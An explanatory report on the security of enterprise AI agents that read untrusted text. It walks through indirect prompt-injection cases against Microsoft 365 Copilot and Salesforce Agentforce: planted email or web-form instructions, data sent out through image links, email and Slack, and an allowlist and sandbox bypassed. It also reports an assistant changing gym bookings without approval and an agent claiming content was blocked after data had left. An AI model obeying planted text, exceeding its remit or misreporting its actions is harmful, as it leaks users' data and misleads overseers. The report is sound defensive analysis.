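# Enterprise AI agents that read untrusted content: sources, permissions, access time and revocation

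## How an agent's reading, authority and access time combine

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and takes actions in other systems, through connected tools, to complete a task. An enterprise agent is one a company runs on its own mail, customer records, code or payment systems. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a similar working description in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

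Unlike older automation, an agent doesn't follow steps fixed in advance. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates the difference with an invoice. An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and decides whether something looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and continues when information is missing. It does this with real permissions, often while reading text that strangers wrote.

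For example, a hypothetical retailer might receive 200 support tickets a day through a public web form. Its support agent reads each ticket, looks up the returns policy in a knowledge base, checks the order in the customer database, writes a reply and, where the policy allows, issues a refund of up to $50. This agent's safety depends on details that a list of its tools leaves out, such as who can file a ticket, which account the refund tool runs under and how long the agent can keep using that tool.

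### One window for everything the agent reads

A language model takes a single stretch of text, its context window, and continues it. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles that text. For the retailer, the harness starts with the operator's instructions, then adds a description of each tool and the ticket. The model's continuation may be a request to look up an order. The harness runs the lookup, appends the result and passes the whole text back to the model, which continues again. After four or five rounds, that single text contains the company's policy, the customer's complaint, a knowledge-base article and an order record.

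Older software can keep data and instructions apart. When a programmer uses a parameterised database query, the command and the value that a customer typed reach the database engine separately, so the engine cannot execute the value as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, argues that language models have no equivalent separation. A model only predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far, and the categories of "data" and "instruction" are ones that people apply to that text.

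Developers use special markers to show whether text came from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to rank these sources so that an operator's instruction should take priority over one in a tool result. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that the application flattens the markers into the same sequence as all the other text. The model learns from examples to associate the markers with authority, and no separate mechanism stops it from following a low-ranked passage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters and written warnings are useful but don't create a hard boundary.

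Models follow the ranking of their instruction sources only loosely, even when nobody is attacking them. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless but mutually incompatible instructions. In one example, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specified a different capitalisation for the same field name. The researchers moved the instructions around without changing their wording and scored about 1.9 million replies.

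When two conflicting lines shared a message, each model followed the first between 72 and 95 percent of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, the first line's advantage shrank, and in most configurations it reversed. In all 24 configurations of the Qwen models, when an operator's line came first, the models followed the later line in more than half of the conflicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the operator when they acted at all. On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model obeyed the operator's policy less often when it was in the operator's slot than when the same text was in a labelled user message. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.9 percent of replies flagged the conflict or hedged.

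These percentages can't be carried over to a commercial support agent, because the tests used conflicting instructions about capital letters rather than attacks, and the largest model tested has 122 billion parameters. Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to recency, the tendency of models to give the latest text more weight. The results only partly support this common explanation. It fits the Qwen 3 models when the conflicting instructions are in separate messages, but not when they are in a single message, where the models follow the earlier one. A company therefore cannot fix the problem by putting its policy in a particular position, because the position that models favour changes with the model and the layout.

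Training against planted text helps a great deal. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 at a rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts on one general test. But when attackers can try again by submitting another ticket, a low success rate does not guarantee that every attack will be blocked.

### Planted instructions and borrowed authority

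These conditions allow indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could do this with material an application was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. The paper notes that people had previously assumed an attacker would type to the model directly. At the retailer, anyone who can fill in the web form can attempt the attack.

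*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) bases its definition on authority. The planted text gains influence over the agent although its source has no legitimate authority to direct it. This matters because honest tickets also contain instructions. A customer who asks for her money back is telling the company to do something, and the agent should take up her request. She is entitled to ask for a refund, but not to rewrite the returns policy or obtain another customer's address. A filter that removed every request from the tickets would leave the agent nothing to work on. A filter that tried to keep only the proper requests would need information about what each writer may ask for, which can't be determined from the text alone.

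The other half of the problem predates language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and Tymshare lost its billing data.

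Hardy found no fault with the code that wrote the debugging output, which had been correct when it was written. A check for forbidden file names would need changing whenever someone added a sensitive file. He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the company and another from the user, but no way to specify which to use for a given write. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which has legitimate authority and is misled into using it for someone who lacks it.

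His solution was to pass capabilities instead of names. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and includes permission to write to it. The user would have to hand over a capability for the output file, and could hand over one for the billing file only if they already had it.

Like the compiler, the support agent depends on two parties, since the retailer gives it the power to issue refunds and the ticket gives it a reason to do so. David C considers the agent a worse case because programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". A ticket can influence what the agent treats as its task, while Tymshare's user could influence only a file name.

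The post therefore recommends limits outside the model. It also passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, once the support agent has opened a customer's ticket, it could see that customer's orders and request a refund, but something else would have to grant it. This is a real drawback for a retailer that bought the agent to settle refunds without staff. The retailer could recover some of the benefit by letting ordinary code approve any refund that the payment record supports.

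An agent can become a confused deputy, using its authority for someone who lacks it, through a direct request as well as through a planted document. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies, gives the example of a malicious insider outside the privileged IT group who asks a patching agent to install an update and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow both.

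### Who wrote the words in a trusted database

Sorting an agent's sources by system, as companies tend to do, is a mistake because the internal customer database holds what the external web form collected. An authoritative source is a system or record that the agent should rely on for facts or instructions. Within a single ticket record, only some fields qualify.

| Field in the retailer's record | Who wrote it | What it can establish |
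|---|---|---|
| Amount paid, purchase date | The payment system | The facts of the purchase |
| Name, delivery note, message | The customer | What the customer typed |
| Attachment | The customer, or whoever made the file | That the customer sent it |
| Staff note | An employee, sometimes pasting from a customer's email | The employee's view, minus the pasted part |
| Earlier summary | The agent, working from the customer's message | No more than the message did |

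The database's access controls can prevent anyone from altering a message after the customer saves it, but they don't make the message trustworthy, because even a trusted database can contain fields written by strangers.

The earlier summary is the easiest row to misjudge because it looks like the company's own text. The Frontier Model Forum warns that corrupt information can enter an agent's memory and keep shaping its decisions long after the original source is gone. A summary that the agent wrote last week and reads today as background can have this effect. The knowledge base is also easy to misjudge if the retailer lets customers post answers beneath its articles, because one search may then return both the returns policy and a stranger's comment on it.

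### Five questions about one support agent

Five questions cover what a list of an agent's tools doesn't show. This report answers them in the same order for each case so that readers can compare the cases in later sections. No agency or standards body has issued these questions. The answers for the retailer's first design are as follows.

1. What are the authoritative sources? The operator's instructions, the returns policy and the payment fields of the order record.
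2. What are the untrusted inputs, meaning any content that someone without authority over the agent can write and the agent may read? The ticket, its attachments and every other field that a customer fills in.
3. What is the acting identity, the account or principal whose permissions apply when the agent calls a tool? A shared service account that can open every ticket and refund any order.
4. What is the access duration, the time for which a permission or credential given to the agent stays usable? Thirty days.
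5. What are the revocation conditions, the events that should end the agent's access before it expires? The retailer has set none.

OpenAI uses two terms to summarize such answers. The reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations that an agent can get to. The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible with enforced controls in place. The model may fail to follow the $50 refund limit if it is only text in the operator's instructions, but a limit in the payment system's code is enforced whatever the model produces. Moving the limit into that code shrinks the blast radius without changing the reachable surface. The figures below assume that the retailer has done this.

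An approval step controls only the action being approved. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each message before it goes out. The agent has already read sensitive records, and it may still be able to send data through another outbound path (any permitted way for data to leave, such as a web request or a loaded image).

Now change the answers one at a time, and leave the tools alone.

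If customers could choose only from a fixed menu of complaints, and no text written by a stranger reached the agent from anywhere else, a stranger could not use text to steer it. Giving the service account power over every order would still be careless. Adding a free-text box lets anyone with a browser try to direct the agent, even though its model, tools and account are unchanged. What such an attempt can achieve depends on the agent's authority and access time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a single injection may do little inside a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions, but may lead to stolen data or altered systems where the agent has broad file access and stored credentials.

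If the agent treats the ticket, rather than the payment record, as the authoritative source for the purchase date, a customer can get a refund on an expired order by lying about the date. This requires no injection, because the agent does its job correctly but uses a date it should have looked up in the payment record.

The identity an agent acts under determines whose records it can open if it is misled. If it works through the customer's own login, it can disclose to that customer only what the customer could already see. If it works as a support employee, it can open whatever that employee can, perhaps including folders unrelated to refunds. If it works through the shared service account, it can open everything. Misuse is also harder to detect afterwards in that case, because actions taken under a trusted agent identity look legitimate in audit logs. The Australian Signals Directorate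 and its co-authors raise this problem in a scenario about a procurement agent.

Two versions of the agent's token illustrate the effect of access duration. A token is a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within set limits until it expires or someone revokes it. One version covers a single ticket for 15 minutes. The other covers all tickets for 30 days, including 6,000 new ones if 200 arrive each day. This example assumes one refund of at most $50 per ticket.

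| The token covers | For 15 minutes | For 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket | 1 ticket, up to $50 | 1 ticket, up to $50, with a month in which to misuse it |
| All tickets | About 2 new tickets, plus everything already in the store | 6,000 new tickets and up to $300,000, plus everything already in the store |

The agent reads the same 6,000 tickets a month under all of these arrangements. If six of them contain planted instructions, the agent encounters six attempted attacks, and a narrow token doesn't make it better at resisting them. The token determines how much a successful attack puts at risk, from one ticket and $50 with the narrowest token to 6,000 tickets and $300,000 with the broadest.

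Limiting a token's scope and limiting its lifetime also reduce different risks. Cutting the broad token's lifetime to 15 minutes helps less than it might seem if last month's tickets are still in the store, because software can copy thousands of records in that time. A short lifetime matters more for tickets that have not arrived yet, and against a thief who steals the token to use later. The $300,000 is a maximum and assumes that nobody notices for a month. If the payment system sent refunds only to the card that paid, most attackers would not profit, but the retailer would still lose money.

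The number of new tickets a token exposes also depends on how soon staff notice a problem and revoke it. If they spot strange refunds on the third day and immediately cancel the broad 30-day token, it will have given access to about 600 new tickets instead of 6,000.

A condition on access works only if some system enforces it. The six agencies describe a ticket-handling agent much like this one, whose owner adds a third-party scheduling component and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The change that should have ended the access had occurred, but no system checked the permission again.

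### Harm without an attacker

Agents also do damage by mistake. In August 2026 ABC News reported on an AI assistant that had changed an Australian gym's booking system, without approval, to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. In its account, no planted text or outsider was involved.

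OpenAI's invoice example can go wrong in a similar way. The agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, so each component permits the payment. But the renewal would commit the company to a contract nobody asked the agent to sign. Long-running tasks and recovery mechanisms may also replay actions, as Li and colleagues point out. For example, a support agent that retries after a timeout could pay the same refund twice.

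Most of the five questions still help here, because a narrow token limits mistakes as well as attacks. But with a 15-minute token for one ticket, the retailer's agent could still refund $50 to a customer who had asked only for a replacement, since it would be using the right account, on the right ticket, within the allowed time. Preventing this requires checking whether the refund is part of the task, which OpenAI treats separately from whether the credential allows it.

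## EchoLeak: an assistant that read email with its user's access

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, disclosed a flaw that let an outsider extract this material by sending one email. Aim named it EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

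The attack needed no obviously dangerous power, such as a payment tool. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot could not send an email on its own. Copilot searched, read and answered, and a list of its tools would have shown none that could send data out of the company.

### From a stranger's email to an outside server

When an employee types a question, Copilot retrieves relevant passages and adds them to the model's context window. According to Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), it searches the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only people inside the company can question Copilot, but anyone who knows an employee's address can add to the mailbox it searches by emailing them.

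The attack began with an email that looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for the model. The employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the search retrieved the email as relevant and its text entered the context window along with internal material. Aim's test email was retrieved for questions on various topics, so an outsider would not have had to guess exactly what the employee would ask.

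The model then followed the planted instructions and put confidential material from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically by sending a request to that address, which delivered the material to the outsider's server. Researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click flaw because the employee didn't have to click anything. The employee did have to use Copilot, and Reddy and Gujral assume that the victim asks it something at least occasionally.

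The two accounts differ on how much could leak. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot access internal files. Ravia limits the leak to what was in the model's context: the chat history, the passages Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Ravia's account is probably more accurate, since his team built the attack and Reddy and Gujral worked only from public material. If he is right, the damage depended heavily on the employee's question. A question about a pending acquisition might have exposed far more than one about holiday leave.

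The attack got past several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, screened incoming content for planted instructions but let the email through. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing them. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch material from elsewhere. Copilot normally named the sources behind an answer, but the planted instructions stopped it from naming the email. At most, the employee saw what looked like a broken image.

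Ravia considers such an email inherently hard, though not impossible, to detect because its instructions could pass for a request to the recipient. The link filter and the browser rule had a similar weakness because each depended on recognising a bad address. None of these safeguards separated a stranger's text from confidential files.

### The score, the dates and the repair

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which counts as critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives this score and Microsoft's one-line description of the flaw as a command injection that discloses information over a network. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record, lists the components that make the score so high: the attack works over a network, has low complexity, and requires no account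 and no action by the user.

Aim built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The vulnerability's identifier dates from 9 April. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May, so the flaw remained exploitable for about four months after the report. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim disclosed the flaw publicly.

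Customers had nothing to install and could have done little to protect themselves before the fix. Ravia says that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour would have prevented the attack. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* instead attributes the exposure to default settings, which implies that a careful administrator could have changed them.

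Reddy and Gujral, relying on public reports, describe two changes by Microsoft. Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and customers can stop it from using external communications in some situations. Stripping links and images makes one attack route harder to use. Excluding outside mail goes further because it keeps the stranger's text out of Copilot's context.

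Nobody has reported a victim, Microsoft told Aim that the flaw had affected no customers, and the vulnerability record lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is fair in the sense that Aim's attack worked against the commercial service.

### What the user's permissions did and did not protect

Copilot acted with the permissions of the employee using it, so it could read only the emails and files that employee could read. This is a much better arrangement than the retailer's shared service account, which could open every ticket. If an outsider emailed a junior salesperson, Copilot could disclose only what that salesperson had permission to open, which excluded the finance director's salary files.

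A permission check determines only whether an employee may open a file, and during EchoLeak every check correctly allowed access. The employee was entitled to read both the internal document and the stranger's email. No rule covered whether a sentence in the email could determine what Copilot did with the document. Copilot used the employee's access to serve both the employee, who wanted an answer about work, and the sender, who wanted a copy of the files.

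Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares it to a low-privileged program on a Unix computer calling a "suid" program, which runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare had the same weakness, but it held a permission that its user lacked, so restricting it to the user's own permissions would have protected the billing file. Copilot already worked within its user's permissions, but those permissions gave the outsider a way to reach the user's own data.

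Inherited access also makes old, careless permissions riskier. Suppose a company once left a folder of acquisition papers open to all 800 of its staff, and nobody has looked at it since. A person would have to know that the folder existed, but Copilot's search can find it whenever someone asks a question about a related subject. An outsider could have emailed all 800 employees and needed only one of them to ask such a question. The vulnerability record marks EchoLeak as automatable, so a mass mailing would have taken little more effort than a single message.

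Shortening Copilot's access would have helped little. The email could sit in the mailbox until the employee asked a suitable question, which gave Copilot a legitimate reason to search, and the leak was complete as soon as the answer appeared on screen. Revoking access in time depends on detecting the attack, and a broken image is weak evidence of one. Reddy and Gujral suggest monitoring for unusual outside requests and temporarily locking the assistant when they occur. That might have limited a mass attack, although the first few victims would already have lost their data.

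### Which single change would have broken the chain

Reddy and Gujral use a grid to assess eight defences against the parts of the attack. Their assessments are reasoned guesses. One sentence in the paper refers to "our tests", but they write in the limitations section that they neither reproduced the attack nor ran any experiments.

Their most thorough proposal is to separate material by source. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the user asked for it. They write that under this rule "EchoLeak fails by design", but their own grid marks the same defence as failing against zero-click leakage. The text seems right about the attack as Aim ran it, because the email would never have entered the context during a question about internal work. The grid's rating makes sense if the employee does ask about outside mail, because the context may still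 contain confidential material from earlier in the conversation. To prevent that leak, the separation would also need to include a new conversation for each outside message.

If an assistant could not combine external email with internal files, an account manager could no longer ask it whether a client's latest email agrees with the internal price list. Questions like this are a large part of the reason to connect an assistant to both. Two research designs, CaMeL and FIDES, label data by origin so that an agent can handle mixed material under stricter rules.

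Closing the automatic outbound path would have been far less disruptive, removing only some pictures and previews from answers. If the browser had blocked all external images and no approved service had fetched external addresses on request, the data would have stayed in the employee's window. Reddy and Gujral rate a strict browser rule as sufficient against the zero-click leak in their grid. But the model would still have followed the stranger's instructions and could have given the employee a misleading answer or a harmful link.

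In principle, a confirmation step would also have worked. Before making any outside request, Copilot would name the destination and ask the employee to agree. An employee who had asked about an internal project would have good reason to be surprised by that question. But the step would also interrupt employees whenever Copilot had a legitimate reason to fetch something, and those who see the same question 20 times a day will probably stop reading it.

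The company could instead have limited Copilot to the document on the employee's screen. Copilot would then have read the email only if the employee opened it and asked about it. This limit defeats the purpose of an assistant meant for finding things, but it may suit staff who handle especially sensitive files.

For EchoLeak alone, closing the outbound path looks like the best tradeoff, because it would have prevented the leak while making Copilot only slightly less useful. Whether it remains the best tradeoff depends on how many other ways data can leave Copilot.

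### Copilot disclosures in 2026

Copilot turned out to have at least three more. On 3 December 2026 the former Aim team, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, published another set of zero-click attacks. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three begin in the same way, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieves in response to an ordinary work question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data then leaves:

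- In one attack, the data left in the address of an image, which Microsoft's Bing service fetched from an outside server.
- Another used a document that Copilot had created and saved. The document contained a link carrying the data, and Microsoft's background processing later followed it.
- The remaining attack used Copilot's ability to run code. The code was supposed to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection, but the researchers got past the restriction and sent data out directly. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6.

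Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. Each repair took between four weeks and three and a half months. Cato knows of no exploitation. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same repair dates.

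ReLeak weakens the case for relying on a stricter browser rule. Such a rule controls only what the employee's browser loads, so it would not have affected a document processed on Microsoft's servers or code run in a sandbox. As Copilot gained abilities, it also gained new ways for data to leave, and somebody had to find and close each one. Keeping outside mail away from internal questions would have stopped all three attacks before the data moved, because each depended on the email entering the context. Despite its drawbacks, that separation therefore looks better at the end of 2026 than it did in June 2025.

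Even that separation would not have covered SearchLeak, which Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) disclosed on 15 June. When an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, text inside the link became a query to Copilot's enterprise search. An outsider had written the query, but it arrived where the employee's own words normally go, so a rule about outside mail would not have applied. The attack could collect emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The data again left through a Microsoft service, in this case Bing, fetching an outside address, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

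Microsoft published its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June. SearchLeak's severity is less clear than EchoLeak's. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked it critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

In August, the data security company Rubrik disclosed an attack that begins when an employee asks Copilot about a malicious document. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how the document gives an outsider a live channel into the employee's session, through which the outsider can send prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next. EchoLeak's sender had to write the instructions in advance and wait for whatever material the employee's question brought in. With ChatMate, the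 outsider can search for material during the session, so the session's length matters much more.

All these cases combined text from an outsider, private data the user could access, and a way to send that data out. Willison, in a note also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, had called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025, and it underlies later rules about which powers an agent may hold together. The entry point changed from an email to a link or a document, and there were more ways to send data out, but Copilot still acted with its user's access.

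For EchoLeak itself, the answers to the five questions are as follows.

| Question | Microsoft 365 Copilot before the fix of May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | The employee's question, for instructions; the company's internal records, for facts |
| Untrusted inputs | Any email from outside the company, opened or not |
| Acting identity | The employee who asked the question |
| Access duration | As long as the employee could use Copilot; neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral describe a shorter limit |
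| Revocation conditions | None that a silent leak would have triggered |

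## Salesforce Agentforce: public web forms that reached customer records

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, in which companies keep records of their customers and sales. Agentforce is its platform for building agents that work on those records. Two security companies showed that a stranger could fill in a public web form and get an Agentforce agent to send customer data out of the company. Noma Security disclosed the first attack, ForcedLeak, in September 2025. Zenity Labs published the second, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026.

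Excluding outside email when Copilot answers internal questions would have stopped the EchoLeak email attack. A sales agent can't follow that rule because employees ask it to handle text from outsiders.

### One record, written by strangers and staff

Both attacks began with Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that collects sales enquiries through a form on a company's public website. A visitor enters a name, employer, email address and perhaps a message, without logging in. Salesforce stores the answers as a lead, its term for the record of a possible customer.

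The sales team uses the lead as the authoritative record of who made an enquiry, when, and what they wanted. But most of this information comes only from what the visitor typed, so the record is also untrusted input. The hypothetical retailer could check a customer's story against its payment system, while a company with a new lead often has nothing to check it against. The record then proves little more than that somebody submitted these words on this date.

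The record gets harder to interpret as staff add to it, because they may paste a stranger's words into their own notes, as at the retailer. Unlike an outside email, which shows its sender, the pasted text has no label showing that it came from outside. The agent fetches it with the same tool it uses for records that staff wrote themselves.

Planting text in a lead is also more dependable than emailing it to a Copilot user. EchoLeak worked only if Copilot's search retrieved the email, whereas a salesperson will sooner or later ask the agent about a new lead by name. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, adds that the planted lead stayed in the database, so every new request about it gave the instructions another chance to work. If the agent ignored them once, it might still follow them when a different colleague asked later, without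 the attacker sending anything more.

### ForcedLeak and the list of trusted addresses

Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. According to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025), Noma put instructions in a Web-to-Lead submission, Agentforce carried them out during an employee's normal use, and CRM data was sent out in a request to a web address that looked trustworthy. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the severity score rose from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10.

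Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs for Agentforce and its Einstein AI products on 8 September, according to the trade site Salesforce Ben. This was the main repair, and it came six weeks after the report. Trusted URLs is a list of approved outside addresses, and the software is supposed to block links and images that point anywhere else. Salesforce also regained control of an expired domain that attackers could have used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

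In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce called the list a "defense-in-depth control" against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". An agent could still obey a stranger's instructions, and the list was meant to keep the data inside when it did. The form still accepted free text, the agent still read that text alongside its instructions, and its tools could still fetch other records.

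Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for odd instructions or formatting, check what visitors type for signs of injection, and clean text from untrusted sources. Searching old leads was still worthwhile after the repair, because a lead planted in August would still have been in the database in October. Input checks work well on fields with a fixed format, since a phone number doesn't need to contain a sentence. They work much less well on the message box, where legitimate visitors also make requests, as the retailer's customers do in their tickets.

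### PipeLeak sent the data by email

In April 2026, less than seven months after Noma's disclosure, a third company, Capsule Security, reported the same pattern. In the attack, which it called PipeLeak, an employee asks Agentforce to review a lead from a public form, and the agent carries out instructions hidden in the lead. According to CSO Online's account, reposted by longform.social, the agent in Capsule's demonstration retrieved lead records with one tool and emailed them to an outsider with another. It could take many records at once, so a single form submission could expose far more than one lead.

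The agent sent an email, which its owner had enabled it to do. It loaded no image and followed no link, so the list of trusted addresses did not apply. The September 2025 fix had closed another outbound path but did not cover email.

Salesforce at first treated the route by which data left as a customer configuration issue, and pointed to the option of having a person approve the agent's actions. Claw Times reports that Salesforce later told VentureBeat it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default for emails that agents send. Companies now get this protection without having to know they need it and change the setting.

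Capsule objected to relying on approval, arguing that it removes the autonomy that companies buy agents for. This is slightly at odds with Capsule's own advice, which included manual oversight, according to TechTarget's summary. The objection is stronger for an agent that answers 200 enquiries overnight than for one that drafts five emails a day.

Before ForcedLeak became public, Zenity demonstrated an attack that neither an address list nor email approval would have stopped. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, planted records in a CRM connected to Salesforce Einstein. A sales representative's routine question about recent cases was enough to trigger the attack, which rerouted customer contacts through an attacker's domains. In this kind of attack, the agent doesn't need to send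 anything out, because it changes a contact record and the company's staff later write to the wrong address. To prevent this, a company has to limit what the agent may change.

### SalesBleed: customer accounts and Slack messages

SalesBleed started from the same form and bypassed the control Salesforce had introduced against ForcedLeak. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that the planted lead caused the agent to query other CRM records and send out what it found. Zenity's demonstration took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The agent put the data in the URL of either an image, which the employee's browser loaded, or a link, which Slack fetched to make a preview. Neither method required the employee to click.

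Zenity wrote that an attacker could have used the planted text to request anything the agent's query tool, Query Records, could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts, contacts and more. In Salesforce, an account is the record of a company that the user does business with. The accounts table would be worth more to a competitor than a table of leads, because it holds what the user's company has learned about its customers, while leads consist largely of what strangers have typed about themselves.

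Antipov reports that Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked some content when the request carrying the data had already gone out. An employee who saw that notice would reasonably have concluded that the protection had worked, and would have carried on. He compares this with a September flaw in Kiro, a coding tool, that let data leave before the user granted permission.

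SalesBleed also made phishing possible, in which a message tricks its readers into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. Through its Slack connection, the agent could reply in a company's internal discussions without asking the employee first and without showing clearly who had prompted the message. An outsider could therefore use a planted lead to post a phishing message under the name of the company's own agent. Employees have much less reason to distrust a reply from an internal tool in a thread they are already reading than a strange email from outside.

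Zenity reported these flaws on 1 June 2026. Poireault dates the full repair of the address list to 18 August, eleven weeks later, and writes that it remedied the issues. This is right for both ways of leaking data, but the Slack repairs took longer. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a report for a Japanese security site, gives the dates on which Zenity confirmed each repair:

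- 19 August for the address list
- 20 August for a label showing who was behind a Slack message
- 21 September for the last repair, which requires the user's confirmation before the agent posts

The label presumably names the employee who was using the agent, since the software cannot detect the outsider's involvement. Colleagues can then ask that employee about a strange message, though some may trust the message more because of the familiar name. The confirmation step is better protection, because a salesperson who asked for a summary of a lead should notice when the agent proposes to post a link in the finance team's channel.

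三村 found no official vulnerability identifier for SalesBleed and no public evidence that anyone had exploited it. Many security teams learn of flaws by matching such identifiers against the software they use, so they may miss this one.

### Whose permissions the agent used

The public accounts of SalesBleed disagree about whose permissions the agent used. Antipov writes that the agent could reach other records that the user asking the question had rights to. 三村 writes that it used permissions granted to the agent itself, and that in Zenity's test environment the part of Agentforce that handled general CRM questions had access to accounts as well as leads.

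At a company with 12,000 customer accounts, a salesperson might be allowed to open 150. If the agent works with her permissions, a planted lead that she asks about can expose at most those 150 to the outsider who planted it. If the agent uses its own account or a shared service account that covers the whole database, the same lead can expose all 12,000. She would be unlikely to notice, because the records the agent reads would never appear on her screen.

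Both writers could be describing the same test accurately. If the person running it had broad access, as a researcher in a trial environment may well have, the agent would have reached the same records under either identity. A company can test its own agent by having an employee who cannot view account records ask it an ordinary question about them. If the answer contains account data, the agent's permissions exceed the employee's.

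Using the employee's identity would still give the agent more access than this job needs. To deal with a new lead, the agent needs that lead and perhaps a check on whether the visitor's employer is already a customer. Ordinary code could make the check and return only yes or no, so an agent that followed the planted text would have no account data to send. This would be less convenient for the salesperson, who would need a separate session without the visitor's message to ask what the company had sold to that employer before, and on what terms.

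### What the repairs left in place

None of Salesforce's reported repairs took this route. Each dealt with the way out that researchers had just demonstrated.

| Repair | What it closed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, after ForcedLeak | Images and links to unapproved addresses, and the expired domain | Email, and a gap in the address list that Zenity later found |
| By April 2026, after PipeLeak | Emails sent without a person's confirmation, by default | The gap in the address list, and unconfirmed Slack replies |
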